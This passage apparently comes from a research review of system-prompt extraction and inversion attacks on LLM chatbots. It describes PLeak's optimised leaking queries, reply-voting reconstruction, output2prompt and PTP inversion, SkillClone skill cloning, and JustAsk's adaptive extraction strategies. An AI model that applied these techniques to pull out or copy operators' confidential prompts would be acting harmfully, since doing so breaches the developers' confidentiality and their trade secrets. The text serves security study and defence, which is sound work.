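Other companies treat the prompt as property. OpenEvidence, which runs an AI search service for doctors, sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, in 2025, alleging that Pathway had used prompt injection to obtain a system prompt that OpenEvidence claimed as a trade secret. US federal law protects a trade secret only if the owner took reasonable steps to keep it secret, and it allows competitors to learn one by reverse engineering. A defendant can argue that questioning a chatbot is reverse engineering, or that a prompt that a few clever questions can extract was poorly guarded. The owner can reply that deceiving the chatbot or breaking the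 terms of use is an improper way to learn a secret.

### Why fragments from different sessions may not fit

Developers revise prompts often, so two genuine fragments may come from different versions. The institute's list of Anthropic's published prompts includes four updates for Claude Sonnet 3.5. After Grok produced antisemitic replies in July 2025, xAI removed a line from its prompt about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The prompt later included a rule against relying on Elon Musk's opinions when someone asks for Grok's own view on certain political questions.

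If a developer revises a prompt every 30 days, someone who collects fragments over 10 days, starting at a random time, has a one-in-three chance of mixing two versions. If the collection takes 30 days, a mixture is practically certain.

Different users can also have different prompts on the same day. Mintlify's *What are system prompts* describes several personalities that ChatGPT offers, such as friendly or cynical, and the instructions vary with the choice. A company may also be testing two wordings on separate groups of users. Two people who compare fragments would then find a conflict and might wrongly dismiss one fragment as invented.

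Dates cause less trouble because, although they make otherwise identical copies differ, they are easy to recognise and set aside. Text about the user is harder to remove. Many chatbots let people add standing instructions in the settings, such as a request for short answers, and some keep notes from earlier conversations. A model asked for its instructions may repeat this material as if the developer had written it. In a small example of the problem, the LessWrong commenter who had obtained the sample conversation with "Human A" then asked Bing Chat for the conversation with "Human B" and received a summary of their own chat.

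Two fragments can therefore disagree for several reasons, and the texts alone may not show which fragment is right. Repeating a request in the same account on the same day rules out some of these reasons. If the answer still varies, the model is probably improvising, although a test that assigns wordings at random to each session would produce the same variation. Liu largely avoided the problem by extracting the Bing rules five sentences at a time within a short exchange, which gave Microsoft little opportunity to change the text partway through.

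## Comparing replies to recover the exact wording

Kevin Liu and Marvin von Hagen had no original to check their copies of the Bing Chat rules against. Two groups of researchers avoided that problem in 2023 and 2024 by trying to extract prompts they already knew. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito compared many replies to pick the most believable one, and a later system called PLeak kept the text that two replies shared. Most of the models they attacked are now several generations old, but in 2026 *Just Ask* still treated agreement between replies as a sign of success.

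### Picking the most believable reply

Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito took their secret prompts from three collections. The first was a set of instructions written by a language model, of which they tested 500. The second consisted of opening messages from shared ChatGPT conversations, such as a request for a haiku about the programming language Haskell. The paper gives the number of these tested as 200, but results such as 72.4 percent are impossible with 200 prompts and fit 500. The third was a list of 153 role descriptions, such as one for a food critic, which come closest to real system prompts.

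The researchers gave each prompt to 11 models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and nine open models from the Alpaca, Vicuna and Llama-2-chat families. None of the models were told to keep the prompt secret. The attack consisted of five handwritten requests and 100 rewordings by GPT-4. Against GPT-4, the researchers used only the 15 most effective requests to save money, although recovering one prompt cost less than a dollar.

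Not every reply repeats the real prompt. To choose among the replies, the researchers trained a smaller language model, DeBERTa, to estimate how much of the secret prompt a reply contains, given the other replies to the same prompt. They trained it on 16,000 examples with known answers, each with the reply being judged first and the others in random order. Because the order can affect the estimate, the attack averages the estimates from eight random orders. It uses the reply with the highest average, unchanged, as its guess and that average as its confidence in the guess.

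A guess passed the looser test if it had at least 90 percent of the prompt's tokens in the right order. Averaged over the three collections, the share of guesses that passed ranged from 68 percent for Alpaca to 95 percent for the largest Llama-2-chat model, with GPT-4 at 86 percent. Between 43 and 74 percent passed the exact test. The tokens missing from a guess can matter. One prompt said to label a number "Good" if it was greater than or equal to 0.5. A guess that left out "or equal to" still passed the looser test, with 90.9 percent of the tokens, but a copy built from it would mislabel 0.5.

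An attacker without the original prompt also has to decide which guesses to trust. Zhang and colleagues accepted a guess if its confidence was above 90 percent. Precision is the share of accepted guesses that are right, and recall is the share of right guesses that the attacker accepts. Suppose 80 of 100 guesses are right and the attacker accepts 60, of which 57 are right. Precision is 57/60, or 95 percent, and recall is 57/80, or 71 percent. In the experiment, precision exceeded 90 percent on every collection for five of the six models in the main results, and was 80 percent for Alpaca. The researchers plotted recall as curves without giving a single figure, but reported that precision stayed high over a wide range of recall.

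High precision means less when nearly every guess is right. On the model-written instructions, 99.8 percent of guesses for the largest Llama-2-chat model passed the looser test, so an attacker could have reached that precision by accepting all of them. The estimate is more useful with Alpaca, where only 54 percent of guesses passed on the same instructions.

The confidence also measures only how much of the secret prompt appears in the guess, not how much of the guess comes from that prompt. One guess at a two-sentence prompt about anagrams scored 100 percent because it contained both sentences, even though it added two that echoed the attacker's request. Attackers can recognise their own words, but an invented rule wouldn't have lowered the score either.

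### Finding better queries on a substitute model

Choosing among replies helps only if at least one of them is right. In *PLeak*, Hui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) sent Zhang and colleagues' requests to 50 applications on Poe, a platform where people publish chatbots, and recovered the exact prompt from only 20 percent of them. They counted a success if any reply matched, so choosing better among the replies would not have raised the figure. Their own system, PLeak, therefore begins by improving the queries.

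The attacker searches for the query on an open substitute model, without contacting the target. The aim is to find one query that makes the model repeat every prompt in a small sample set (16 prompts in most of the tests). The query usually starts as 8 to 16 random tokens. For each position, a program estimates which replacement tokens would most increase the probability of a word-for-word repetition, tries the most promising ones and keeps the best. It stops when no replacement helps. A model that has started repeating a text tends to continue, so the program first targets the opening 30 or 50 tokens of each sample prompt and then extends the target step by step. The search took about two hours on one graphics card for a model with seven billion parameters.

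The attack then depends on a query found on one model also working on another. A query found on LLaMA-2 recovered at least 90 percent of a set of role prompts exactly from each of three other open models. Other pairings did worse. With a query found on GPT-J, Falcon's output contained the whole prompt 63 percent of the time.

### Keeping what two replies share

In the second phase, the attacker sends several of these queries to the real application and combines the replies:

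1. Collect the reply to each query and undo any change of format that the query requested as a precaution against output filters.
2. Compare every pair of replies and find the sentences that both contain.
3. Keep the longest shared text as the reconstruction.

The method compares every pair of replies, which makes six pairs for four replies, and keeps the longest text that any two share. This works only if accidental additions, such as a greeting or an invented rule, rarely appear in the same words in two replies. As printed, the algorithm also compares each reply with itself, so it would always select the longest reply. This is probably a mistake, because the explanation beside it refers to the common text between any two responses.

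Suppose the prompt for Robin, the camping shop's assistant, has only three sentences: "You are Robin, a cheerful former mountain guide. Never discuss competitors. Never offer more than 15 percent off." Three queries each produce a slightly garbled reply.

| Reply | Persona | Competitors | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | You are Robin, a cheerful former mountain guide. | Never discuss competitors. | Never offer more than 50 percent off. |
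| 2 | You are Robin, a cheerful mountain guide. | Never discuss competitors. | Never offer more than 15 percent off. |
| 3 | You are Robin, a cheerful former mountain guide. | Never discuss our competitors. | Never offer more than 15 percent off. |

Replies 1 and 2 share only the sentence about competitors, replies 1 and 3 share only the persona, and replies 2 and 3 share only the discount. The persona is the longest shared text, at eight words, so PLeak's method returns only that and loses both of the shop's rules. An attacker who kept every shared sentence, not just the longest, would recover the whole prompt. Zhang and colleagues' method would return one full reply, including its error.

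### How often PLeak succeeded

Hui and colleagues first tested PLeak on five open models, each with five sets of prompts. It recovered an average of 82 percent of prompts exactly, ignoring punctuation, with a range of 33 to 100 percent. The substitute and the target were the same kind of model, which helps the attack. In the worst case, 87 percent of the reconstructions contained the complete prompt, but most of those also had extra text. In one test on LLaMA-2, exact recoveries fell from 97 to 56 percent when the model sampled words partly at random instead of searching for the most probable sequence.

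For the test on Poe, the researchers chose 50 applications with public prompts so they could check the results. They used four queries found on LLaMA-2.

| Result on 50 Poe applications | One query | Four queries combined |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction contains the whole prompt | 30 | 36 |
| Reconstruction is exactly the prompt, ignoring punctuation | 21 | 34 |

Combining replies produced 13 more exact reconstructions. Six came from recovering more prompts in full, 36 instead of 30. The other seven came from removing added text, as the number of reconstructions that contained the whole prompt plus extra text fell from nine to two.

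The prompts on Poe averaged about 97 tokens, far shorter than the Claude prompts in public collections. Zhang and colleagues found longer prompts only slightly harder to recover, but they excluded shared conversations with more than 256 tokens. PLeak did less well in later tests. It scored below the newer attack in *Just Ask* on all five production assistants tested, and Nayan and colleagues' detector cut its exact recoveries to 1 percent or less.

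### Voting on each word

PLeak's rule rejects a whole sentence because of one wrong word. An attacker could instead line up the replies, so that a missing word doesn't shift all the later ones, and take the majority version at each position. In Robin's case, two of the three replies include "former", two leave out "our" and two have 15 percent. The vote recovers the full prompt, although every reply contains an error. Zhang and colleagues mention that a guess could draw on all the replies, but found choosing one worked well enough.

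Suppose each word is wrong in 10 percent of replies and the errors are independent. The chance that at least two of three replies get a given word wrong is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028,

or 2.8 percent. The vote may do slightly better than that, because two wrong replies can contain different wrong words, which leaves the attacker with a tie but not a false answer. In a 300-word prompt, a single reply would have 30 wrong words on average, and the vote would reduce that to about eight. With five replies, the figure falls to 0.9 percent, or fewer than three words.

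Matching whole sentences works poorly when each word has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. A 20-word sentence comes out right in 12 percent of replies (0.9²⁰), and two given replies both have it right only 1.5 percent of the time. PLeak's comparison needs replies with very few errors, which its optimised queries often produced.

### Joining pieces, and losing them

When each reply contains only part of the prompt, the attacker has to put the parts in order. If one reply ends with "mountain guide. Never discuss competitors" and another begins with "Never discuss competitors. Never offer", the shared words show where they join. The overlap has to be long enough to appear only once in the prompt. If the first reply had ended at "Never", either of the shop's two rules could have come next.

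Fragments that don't overlap can't be put in order by matching shared text. Three sentences can go in six orders, and ten can go in more than 3.6 million. Numbering or a phrase such as "the rule above" may help, and so may asking the model what comes next, as Liu did with Bing Chat. The order may hardly matter to someone copying a shop's chatbot, because two unrelated rules work in either order. It matters more when one rule makes an exception to another.

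Keeping only shared text also discards anything that appears in just one reply, even if it is genuine. Suppose the line with Robin's staff code word appears in 20 percent of replies. With four replies, there is a 59 percent chance that at least one contains it, but only an 18 percent chance that at least two do. Even then, another pair may share a longer text and be chosen instead.

One of Hui and colleagues' published reconstructions is missing a sentence from the original prompt. The prompt sets up a role-play at a sports match, and the missing sentence describes someone snatching a water bottle. The next sentence, in which the user follows "the hand" to see who is drinking, makes little sense without it. The published example doesn't show whether any reply included the missing sentence.

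The researchers also suggest that an attacker could collect a prompt a little at a time over several queries, but they leave this for future work. Their success rates therefore don't measure how well an attacker could assemble a prompt from small fragments.

### Mistakes that replies share

Voting helps much less if the replies make the same mistakes. Suppose again that each word is wrong 10 percent of the time, but that for 5 percent of words every reply has the same error, and the remaining errors are independent. A majority of three is then wrong about 5.8 percent of the time, about twice as often as before. Adding more replies can't bring the error rate below 5 percent.

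In one example from Poe, the prompt described Kevin, a tired cashier who speaks in "a very tried tone", and the reconstruction corrected "tried" to "tired". Two of PLeak's four queries mentioned checking the spelling, so two replies may well have made the same correction. Comparing them would then have confirmed a word that was not in the original.

The same problem arises in judging whether a sentence is genuine at all. Suppose an attacker gives a sentence even odds of being genuine, expects a genuine one to appear in 90 percent of replies, and finds it in all three replies collected. If a model would invent that sentence in only 1 percent of replies, it is almost certainly genuine. But if it is a stock phrase such as "be helpful and polite", which the model might invent in 60 percent of replies, the probability rises only to 77 percent. If the model would invent the phrase as often as it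 would repeat a real one, the probability stays at 50 percent, however many replies the attacker collects. Repetition is therefore stronger evidence for an unusual rule than for a stock phrase.

In *Just Ask*, all 41 models in the main test gave answers consistent enough to count as successful extractions, yet 11 named the wrong developer. Six of the 11 never named the right one, even when the researchers tried different approaches. The researchers attribute these errors to training on text from other companies' models. They acknowledge that, without a known original, their score measures agreement rather than accuracy.

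In March 2024, Zhang and colleagues extracted Claude 3 Sonnet's system prompt in Spanish, French and Portuguese. The three versions agreed closely when translated back into English. All three lacked the same three sentences from a public version dated nine days earlier, and all three had an extra sentence about being unable to open links or videos. The researchers thought it plausible that the prompt had changed since then, which would explain both differences. But the missing sentences all concerned controversial opinions or stereotypes, and the model might instead have left them out every time. Agreement between the three languages doesn't show which explanation is right, because the same model produced all the replies.

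A test of functional similarity can catch some errors that comparing replies misses, and Hui and colleagues suggest running one against the real application. Zhang and colleagues used a similar comparison to identify a service's model. They gave their guessed prompt to six candidate models and chose the one whose outputs were most like the service's. They were right in 72 percent of 60 cases.

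## Inferring a prompt from ordinary answers

Comparing replies works only if the model quotes at least pieces of its prompt, whereas prompt inversion infers the prompt from answers that don't quote it. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov trained a language model, output2prompt, that takes a batch of ordinary answers and writes a prompt that could have produced them. It usually gets the chatbot's role and subject right, but seldom the wording.

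### Starting from probabilities

An earlier method could not work from text alone because it needed the probability that a language model gives every token in its vocabulary before picking one. For Llama-2, an open model from Meta, that is a list of 32,000 probabilities. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) showed that a single such list contains a surprising amount of information about the text before it. They took 100 Wikipedia passages, replaced one word in the first sentence of each with a synonym, and compared the probabilities before and after. The probabilities still differed well past the replaced word. Much of the remaining difference was in the probabilities of unlikely tokens, which almost never appear in the output.

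Morris and colleagues trained T5, a small language model with 222 million parameters, to turn the probabilities back into a prompt. The training data paired 2.33 million instructions with the probabilities that Llama-2 produced after each one. T5 exactly recovered 27 percent of instructions it had not seen, and its BLEU score was 59. (Papers on inversion multiply BLEU and cosine similarity by 100, so 59 means 0.59.) On the chat version of Llama-2, it exactly recovered 23 percent.

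On the plain version of Llama-2, the best of 20 handwritten requests for the prompt recovered 37 percent of prompts exactly, more than the inverter did. On the chat version, which was instructed to keep the prompt secret, none of the 20 requests recovered any prompt exactly, so inversion is most useful when a model does not reveal its prompt when asked.

Most services don't show the full list of probabilities. Some let users raise the score of a chosen token, and Morris and colleagues used this to measure the gap between each token's score and the highest score. They searched for the smallest increase that made the token the most likely one, halving the range with each query. At ten queries per token, for example, 32,000 tokens would take 320,000 queries for one prompt.

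They also tried to invert a single text reply, but BLEU fell to 26 and they recovered no prompt exactly. One reply contains much less information than a full list of probabilities. For example, "Bogotá" could answer a question about Colombia's capital or someone's birthplace. Zhang and colleagues made up for this by collecting many replies.

### How output2prompt combines answers

If *x* is the hidden prompt and *y*₁ to *y*ₙ are the answers, output2prompt estimates

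*p*(*x* | *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ),

the probability of each possible prompt given all the answers together. In training, it sees known prompts with the answers they produced, and adjusts its parameters to make the true prompt more probable. To attack an unknown prompt, it writes one token at a time, always choosing the most probable. The result reads like a complete prompt even when the answers contain little evidence, because the inverter fills gaps with what its training prompts usually contained.

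With a system prompt *x*, each answer also depends on the user's question. The answer to question *u*ᵢ is *y*ᵢ = *f*(*x* ⊕ *u*ᵢ), where *f* is the language model and ⊕ joins two texts. The inverter receives only the answers, but it can still learn what each kind of answer reveals because the attacker asks the same questions in training and in the attack.

Memory was the main technical obstacle. Like its predecessor, output2prompt uses T5, which has an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the result. A standard encoder compares every token with every other token, so if *n* answers of *l* tokens each are joined into one text, memory use grows with *n*²*l*². Zhang and colleagues encode each answer separately, so tokens are compared only within their own answer and memory use grows with *nl*². For 64 answers of 64 tokens each, this reduces the number of comparisons from about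 16.8 million to about 262,000.

The decoder combines the fragments, since it can still use all the encodings as it generates the prompt. When Zhang and colleagues averaged the encodings into one instead, the inverter learned much less well. That makes sense if different answers reveal different parts of the prompt, because averaging would dilute a detail that appears in only one answer.

In a test with 16 answers per prompt, encoding each answer separately instead of comparing tokens across answers reduced memory use from 29.6 to 7.4 gigabytes. Accuracy fell slightly, from 60.6 to 56.8 on BLEU and from 25 to 21 percent of prompts recovered exactly. The lower memory use made it practical to train on many answers per prompt, and training took four hours on one graphics card. For user prompts, 30,000 training examples were enough, compared with more than two million for the earlier method.

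### Four questions, 64 answers

Zhang and colleagues knew of no large public collection of system prompts, so they made one. They took the names and descriptions of 26,000 GPTs, custom chatbots published in OpenAI's GPT Store, and had GPT-3.5 write a system prompt of about 200 tokens for each. They used 25,000 of these prompts for training and 1,000 for testing.

They then made four separate requests of each chatbot: 16 short descriptions of itself, 16 questions a user might ask it, 16 situations where it would be useful, and 16 comparisons with ChatGPT. None of these is a request for the instructions, and the chatbot can answer without quoting them, so a filter that looks for quotations may find nothing to block.

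The 64 answers are therefore four lists of 16 items each. The model wrote each list in one conversation so that the items would not repeat. Zhang and colleagues don't state whether they asked the four questions in separate conversations. An attacker would need at most four sessions, and perhaps only one, so this experiment doesn't test whether an attacker can combine fragments from many sessions.

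The questions also suit the synthetic prompts unusually well. GPT-3.5 had to write each prompt as a description of the chatbot, beginning with the words "GPT Description:", so the chatbot can describe itself by paraphrasing its prompt. Real prompts often contain rules for particular situations, which are less relevant when a chatbot introduces itself.

### The gist without the wording

The results below are for an inverter trained only on synthetic prompts. The role descriptions come from the list of 153 that Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito used. The last column shows GPT-4o's judgments of whether the original and reconstructed prompts would probably produce similar outputs.

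| System prompts | Number tested | Cosine similarity | BLEU | Judged similar in function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 1,000 | 98.1 | 36.8 | 99% |
| Real GPT Store prompts | 29 | 89.9 | 6.4 | 66% |
| Role descriptions | 103 | 83.9 | 2.1 | 77% |

The BLEU score shows that much of the wording differed even on synthetic prompts, whose style the inverter had learned. On real prompts, very little matched. The 66 percent in the last column is 19 prompts out of 29, so one different judgement would change it by more than three percentage points.

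Further training on 50 examples of the kind being tested raised cosine similarity to 92.0 and BLEU to 14.7 for the role descriptions. For the real GPT Store prompts, both scores fell slightly. Those prompts may vary too much for 50 examples to help.

One reconstruction correctly describes a programming assistant called GitHub Copilot that explains code and generates tests, but it omits four rules from the real prompt. Those rules require the assistant to give a specified name, follow Microsoft's content policies, keep answers short and impersonal, and plan in pseudocode before writing any code. The reconstruction also adds a claim that the assistant learned from a vast amount of code, which is plausible but not in the original.

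A competitor could have written much of that reconstruction from the product's advertising. The rules that the inverter missed may be the useful part for someone who wants to build a similar product. The method does better when the prompt is mostly a description, as it is for many simple GPTs.

Zhang and colleagues trained the inverter on answers from GPT-3.5, but it also worked on answers from four other models, each tested with 200 synthetic prompts. Cosine similarity stayed between 97.2 and 98.4. BLEU varied far more. It was 36.7 on Mixtral, about the same as on GPT-3.5, but 20.2 on GPT-4 and 12.6 on Qwen1.5. An attacker may therefore be able to recover the gist of a prompt without knowing which model a chatbot uses, at least when the prompt is of a familiar kind.

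Length limits the inverter more severely, because it had learned to write prompts of about 200 tokens whatever the length of the original. Its reconstructions averaged 173 tokens for prompts averaging 108, and 204 tokens for prompts averaging 433. The reconstructions of the longer prompts must have lost a great deal of detail, but their cosine similarity to the originals was still 97.4. At best, the inverter would produce a short summary of the 16,739-word Claude prompt that Ásgeir Thor Johnson extracted.

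### Why high cosine scores can mislead

Failed attempts can also have high cosine similarity, so a score of 89.9 does not necessarily mean a reconstruction is close to perfect. Zhang and colleagues tried 27 requests to get the chat version of Llama-2 to reveal a user's prompt. The replies contained no exact copies and had an average BLEU of only 11.1, yet their average cosine similarity was 85.8.

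If 85.8 counts as zero and 100 as perfect, the 89.9 for real GPT Store prompts is 29 percent of the way to perfect, and the 98.1 for synthetic prompts is 87 percent. This comparison is rough because the failed attempts involved different prompts, but it suggests that the result for real prompts is much weaker than it looks, while the result for synthetic prompts is good.

The high starting point comes partly from the embedding model, which gives fairly similar lists of numbers to many texts that have little in common. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used a newer embedding model, also from OpenAI. With it, requests to reveal the prompt averaged only 44 on synthetic system prompts, while output2prompt scored 91. The gap confirms that output2prompt recovers the meaning of synthetic prompts, but Ye and colleagues did not test real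 ones.

GPT-4o's judgements also have problems. One role description asked the model to act as a talent coach who suggests what a curriculum for a job should contain and which questions a candidate should be able to answer. Output2prompt's first reconstruction had a cosine similarity of 85.7, and GPT-4o judged it similar in function. After further training, the cosine similarity rose to 94.6, but GPT-4o judged the new reconstruction different.

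Zhang and colleagues checked this case by running all three prompts. They asked each version what a front-end engineer's curriculum should include, and got similar paragraphs on web technologies followed by two interview questions. This suggests that GPT-4o was wrong to reject the later reconstruction. But they tried only one request, and it specified a short paragraph followed by two questions, so much of the similarity came from the request itself.

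### When more answers stop helping

Two answers were enough for output2prompt to beat the probability-based method on cosine similarity, and 32 were enough on BLEU. Going from 64 to 256 answers raised BLEU only from 56.8 to 57.7 and lowered cosine similarity from 96.8 to 96.5.

These figures come from tests on user prompts, where the researchers ran the same hidden prompt repeatedly. Later answers mostly repeat earlier ones, so each adds fewer bits than the information bound on queries allows. The inverter may also make poor use of more than 64 answers, since it was trained on 64 per prompt.

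The limit could be different for a system prompt, because the attacker can ask different questions. Sixty-four more descriptions of Robin, the camping shop's assistant, would probably add little, but one question about boots could reveal the rule on returns. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how results change as an attacker asks about more topics.

Variety also matters when the question stays the same. A model's temperature setting controls how randomly it chooses its words. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 1 to 1.5 while collecting many answers to one question, BLEU rose from 45.0 to 56.9. They suspect the differences between answers carry useful information. When Ye and colleagues worked from only one answer, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 lowered their own method's BLEU from 35.4 to 30.1. An operator who makes answers more random may therefore hinder an attacker who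 sees one answer but help one who collects many.

Some questions reveal much more about a prompt than others. *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared answers given under an original prompt, a paraphrase of it, and a prompt for a different task in the same field. Across seven sets of questions, the choice of prompt explained on average 24.4 percent of the variation in how similar the answers were. The figure was 42.9 percent for maths problems, where prompts can change how a model sets out its reasoning, but only 1.7 percent for a general knowledge test, where most questions have one accepted answer. If a customer asks Robin how many metres are in a kilometre, the answer will reveal little about the prompt except perhaps a cheerful tone.

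### Rules that ordinary answers don't reveal

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that output2prompt may fail to recover exact text, such as examples of good answers in the developer's prompt. The model can imitate these examples without repeating them, and many different examples could produce the same behavior.

Their other example is a prompt that tells the chatbot to act as a historical analyst until the user enters the word "CHANGE", and then as a futuristic technologist. Someone who doesn't know the word would see only the historical analyst's answers, so output2prompt would reconstruct only that half of the prompt.

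A better inverter would not solve this problem. Suppose *x* is Robin's full prompt, *x*′ is the same prompt without the line about the code word "juniper", and *y* is everything the attacker has collected. By Bayes' rule,

*p*(*x* | *y*) / *p*(*x*′ | *y*) = [*p*(*x*) / *p*(*x*′)] × [*p*(*y* | *x*) / *p*(*y* | *x*′)].

If the code word has no effect on ordinary answers, *y* is equally likely under both prompts and the last fraction equals 1. The attacker then learns nothing from *y* about whether the line exists, even if *y* contains 64,000 answers instead of 64.

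In a real language model, the fraction may not be exactly 1. Morris and colleagues' experiment with synonyms showed that changing one word can affect token probabilities much later in the text. But the change mostly affected tokens that the model rarely chooses, so a code word would be very hard to identify from the text of ordinary replies.

The attacker could try guessing the code word. For example, if it were equally likely to be any of 20,000 common words, 1,000 different guesses would have a 5 percent chance of finding it. Those guesses would also look much less like ordinary customer questions.

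Ordinary rules can be hard to confirm too. If Robin refuses to discuss a competitor, the refusal could come from the prompt or from the model's general training. Ye and colleagues give a simple example of this ambiguity. "3-1" and "1+1" both produce the answer 2, so you can't tell from the answer which one the user typed.

### Newer inversion methods

Ye and colleagues start from the idea that a model that turns prompts into answers already contains much of what is needed to recover prompts from answers. Feeding answers directly back into a model does not work. In a test with GPT-2, this method scored below 5 on BLEU. Their system, Inv²A, therefore trains a new encoder to convert answers into the kind of internal numbers the original model uses. The unchanged original model then writes the prompt from those numbers.

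Inv²A trains its encoder in two phases. The encoder first learns to give similar representations to different answers from the same prompt, so that random differences in wording matter less. It then learns from pairs of answers and known prompts. Because the original model already handles part of the reconstruction, Inv²A matched output2prompt's performance with 20 to 30 percent of the training data.

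Ye and colleagues tested hidden system prompts from Zhang and colleagues' collection, all of them synthetic. For each of 500 test prompts, they asked eight questions and collected one answer to each. Inv²A scored 24.3 on BLEU, against 21.3 for output2prompt, and 92.8 against 91.4 on cosine similarity. GPT-4o rated Inv²A's reconstructions 94.2 and output2prompt's 79.2. Exact recovery was rare, at 0.4 percent, or two of the 500 prompts. On user prompts, which were generally shorter and simpler, Inv²A recovered 10.4 percent exactly and output2prompt 4.0 percent.

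The method needs the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model works. Ye and colleagues argue that this is realistic because companies such as DeepSeek and Qwen publish the weights of models that they also offer as web services. The method can't be used directly on a chatbot whose developer keeps the weights private. Ye and colleagues also tested encoders trained on one open model with others. The encoders still worked fairly well, but those tests used only user prompts.

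*PTP* (Suhail, Naidu and colleagues, 2026) infers a prompt from only one answer, without the model's weights. It uses previous-token prediction, in which an inverter predicts each token from the ones after it, the reverse of an ordinary language model. Given an answer, the inverter can generate the prompt by continuing backwards from the answer's first token.

The researchers had the target model generate up to 256 tokens from each of the roughly 150,000 tokens in its vocabulary. One pass through the vocabulary produces about 38 million tokens and takes roughly an hour on one powerful graphics card. They reversed the token order of these texts and trained a new model on them from scratch. They then trained the new model further on 400 prompts of about 25 to 30 tokens each, taken from shared ChatGPT conversations and paired with the target model's answers.

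On 100 other prompts from the same source, Suhail and colleagues report an "exact match" score of 64.8 percent for PTP and 25.4 percent for the best version of output2prompt. The target was a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. The score may be the average share of tokens that matched. It is probably not the share of prompts recovered word for word, because an exactly recovered prompt has a token F1 of 100, so PTP's average F1 would then be at least 64.8, and it was 63.6.

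PTP was better at recovering the wording, with a BLEU of 63.1 against 40.6 for output2prompt. Output2prompt did slightly better on cosine similarity, at 89.4 against 86.1. PTP's advantage in wording depends on a close match between the inverter and the target model. When the answers came from Llama-2, PTP's BLEU fell to 17, although its cosine similarity was still 84.

Suhail and colleagues tested PTP on user prompts, not hidden system prompts. An answer to a short user prompt normally responds to all of it, but an answer from Robin responds mainly to the customer's question and may reflect only one or two of the 20 rules. No method can recover the other rules from that answer unless they happened to affect it. To attack a long system prompt, PTP would need a way to combine many answers, as output2prompt does.

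| Method | What the attacker needs | What the researchers tested |
|---|---|---|
| output2prompt | Text of several answers | User prompts, role descriptions, synthetic system prompts and 29 real GPT Store prompts |
| Inv²A | Text of one or more answers, and the model's weights | User prompts and synthetic system prompts |
| PTP | Text of one answer | User prompts |

Other methods ask an existing language model to guess the prompt. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) credits Sha and Zhang with pioneering research on prompt stealing. Their method first classifies the type of prompt, then has ChatGPT reconstruct it. Zhang and colleagues avoided this approach because ChatGPT might refuse to help, or change without notice. PRSA, another system in the survey, improves its guesses by altering them and testing them on the target model. According to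 Zhang and colleagues, this testing makes PRSA easier for a service to notice and block.

### Copying what a prompt does

Someone who wants to copy a product may not need its prompt. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) distinguishes prompt stealing from prompt leaking. Prompt stealing infers a prompt from behaviour and mainly allows imitation, while prompt leaking reveals the text itself and can also expose sensitive instructions.

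Suhail and colleagues measured functional similarity by giving each reconstructed prompt back to the target model and comparing the new answer with the original. Answers from PTP's prompts had a cosine similarity of 88.1. Reverse prompt engineering, a search method in which a language model proposes and refines guesses, scored 88.8, although its reconstructed prompts had a BLEU of only 2.4. The 88.8 score is uncertain, with a reported margin of more than nine points, but it shows how a prompt with almost none of the original wording can produce answers with a similar meaning.

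An attacker can also write a program that behaves like the service without recovering its prompt. *Behavioral Skill Reconstruction* (Hua, Xu and Li, 2026) does this for hidden "skills", which are packages of instructions, scripts and data that an AI agent loads when a task requires them. A skill is not a system prompt, but its owner may want to keep it secret for the same reasons. The attacker sees the skill's public description and can submit only tasks the skill is meant to handle.

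Hua and colleagues explain their system, SkillClone, with an invented skill that labels documents urgent, review or normal. The skill labels a 500-word text about a budget review normal, but labels the same text review when it has 501 words, so the review label requires more than 500 words. It labels a 600-word text on a neutral subject normal, so length alone is not enough. SkillClone writes a program that follows these rules, runs both the program and the real skill on new documents, and investigates any disagreement.

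This kind of comparison recovers details that output2prompt tends to lose. An inverter given general answers might recover only the fact that Robin offers discounts, whereas haggling would reveal the exact limit. But the attacker has to know what to vary, and a friendly tone is harder to express as a program than a discount limit.

The researchers tested 30 skills, 21 of which they had collected from public sources. On the model where the attack worked best, SkillClone recovered some hidden function from 18 of those 21, and it copied several fixed procedures exactly. The researchers counted a function only if the same model could not reproduce it from the public description alone. This is stricter than measuring cosine similarity, which also counts matches that anyone could have guessed from the product's name.

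Hua and colleagues report that Daydreaming, a similar system that Tsai and colleagues developed at about the same time, recovered 86.8 percent of the skills' capability with a median of 32 queries. The evaluation covered only seven skills on four models. Hua and colleagues also found that making the public description less detailed didn't consistently protect the skills, since the attacker could still learn from the answers.

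SkillClone can miss the same kind of rule that inversion misses. Its initial hypothesis about which factors matter comes from the public description and general knowledge, so it may never test a factor that neither suggests. A hidden rule that treats one particular customer differently could go undiscovered, like Robin's code word.

The owner of a prompt can use similar comparisons to look for copies. Chen and colleagues' method sends the same questions to the original and a suspected copy, then checks whether their answers are more alike than those from an unrelated prompt. They measured success as the chance that a true copy scores higher than an unrelated prompt, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. That chance averaged 0.876 when the original and the copy used the same model and 0.725 when they used different ones. The copies in these tests were paraphrases, so the method doesn't depend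 on finding stolen wording. But it is easy to disrupt when answers are short. In one such task, adding one sentence that asked for a formal tone reduced that chance from 0.978 to 0.547.

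## Experiments on commercial assistants and agents

The prompts that output2prompt reconstructed were about 200 tokens long, and those that PLeak recovered on Poe averaged about half that. Commercial assistants often have far longer prompts. Many are also agents, programs that use a language model and tools to carry out tasks, and an agent may show its user only the finished result. Two studies from 2026 come closer to these conditions. *Just Ask* presents JustAsk, an attacking agent that uses the results of earlier questions to choose the next one. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents ExtraHerO, which rebuilds a long prompt section by section. The two studies' findings seem to conflict on whether telling a model to keep its prompt secret helps.

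### Choosing the next question

JustAsk can use 28 conversational strategies. Half of them fit in one message and half take several turns. Some change the form of the request, while others use social pressure such as flattery. The agent records how often each strategy works and picks the strategy *s* with the highest value of

*r*ₛ + *c*√(ln *N* / *n*ₛ).

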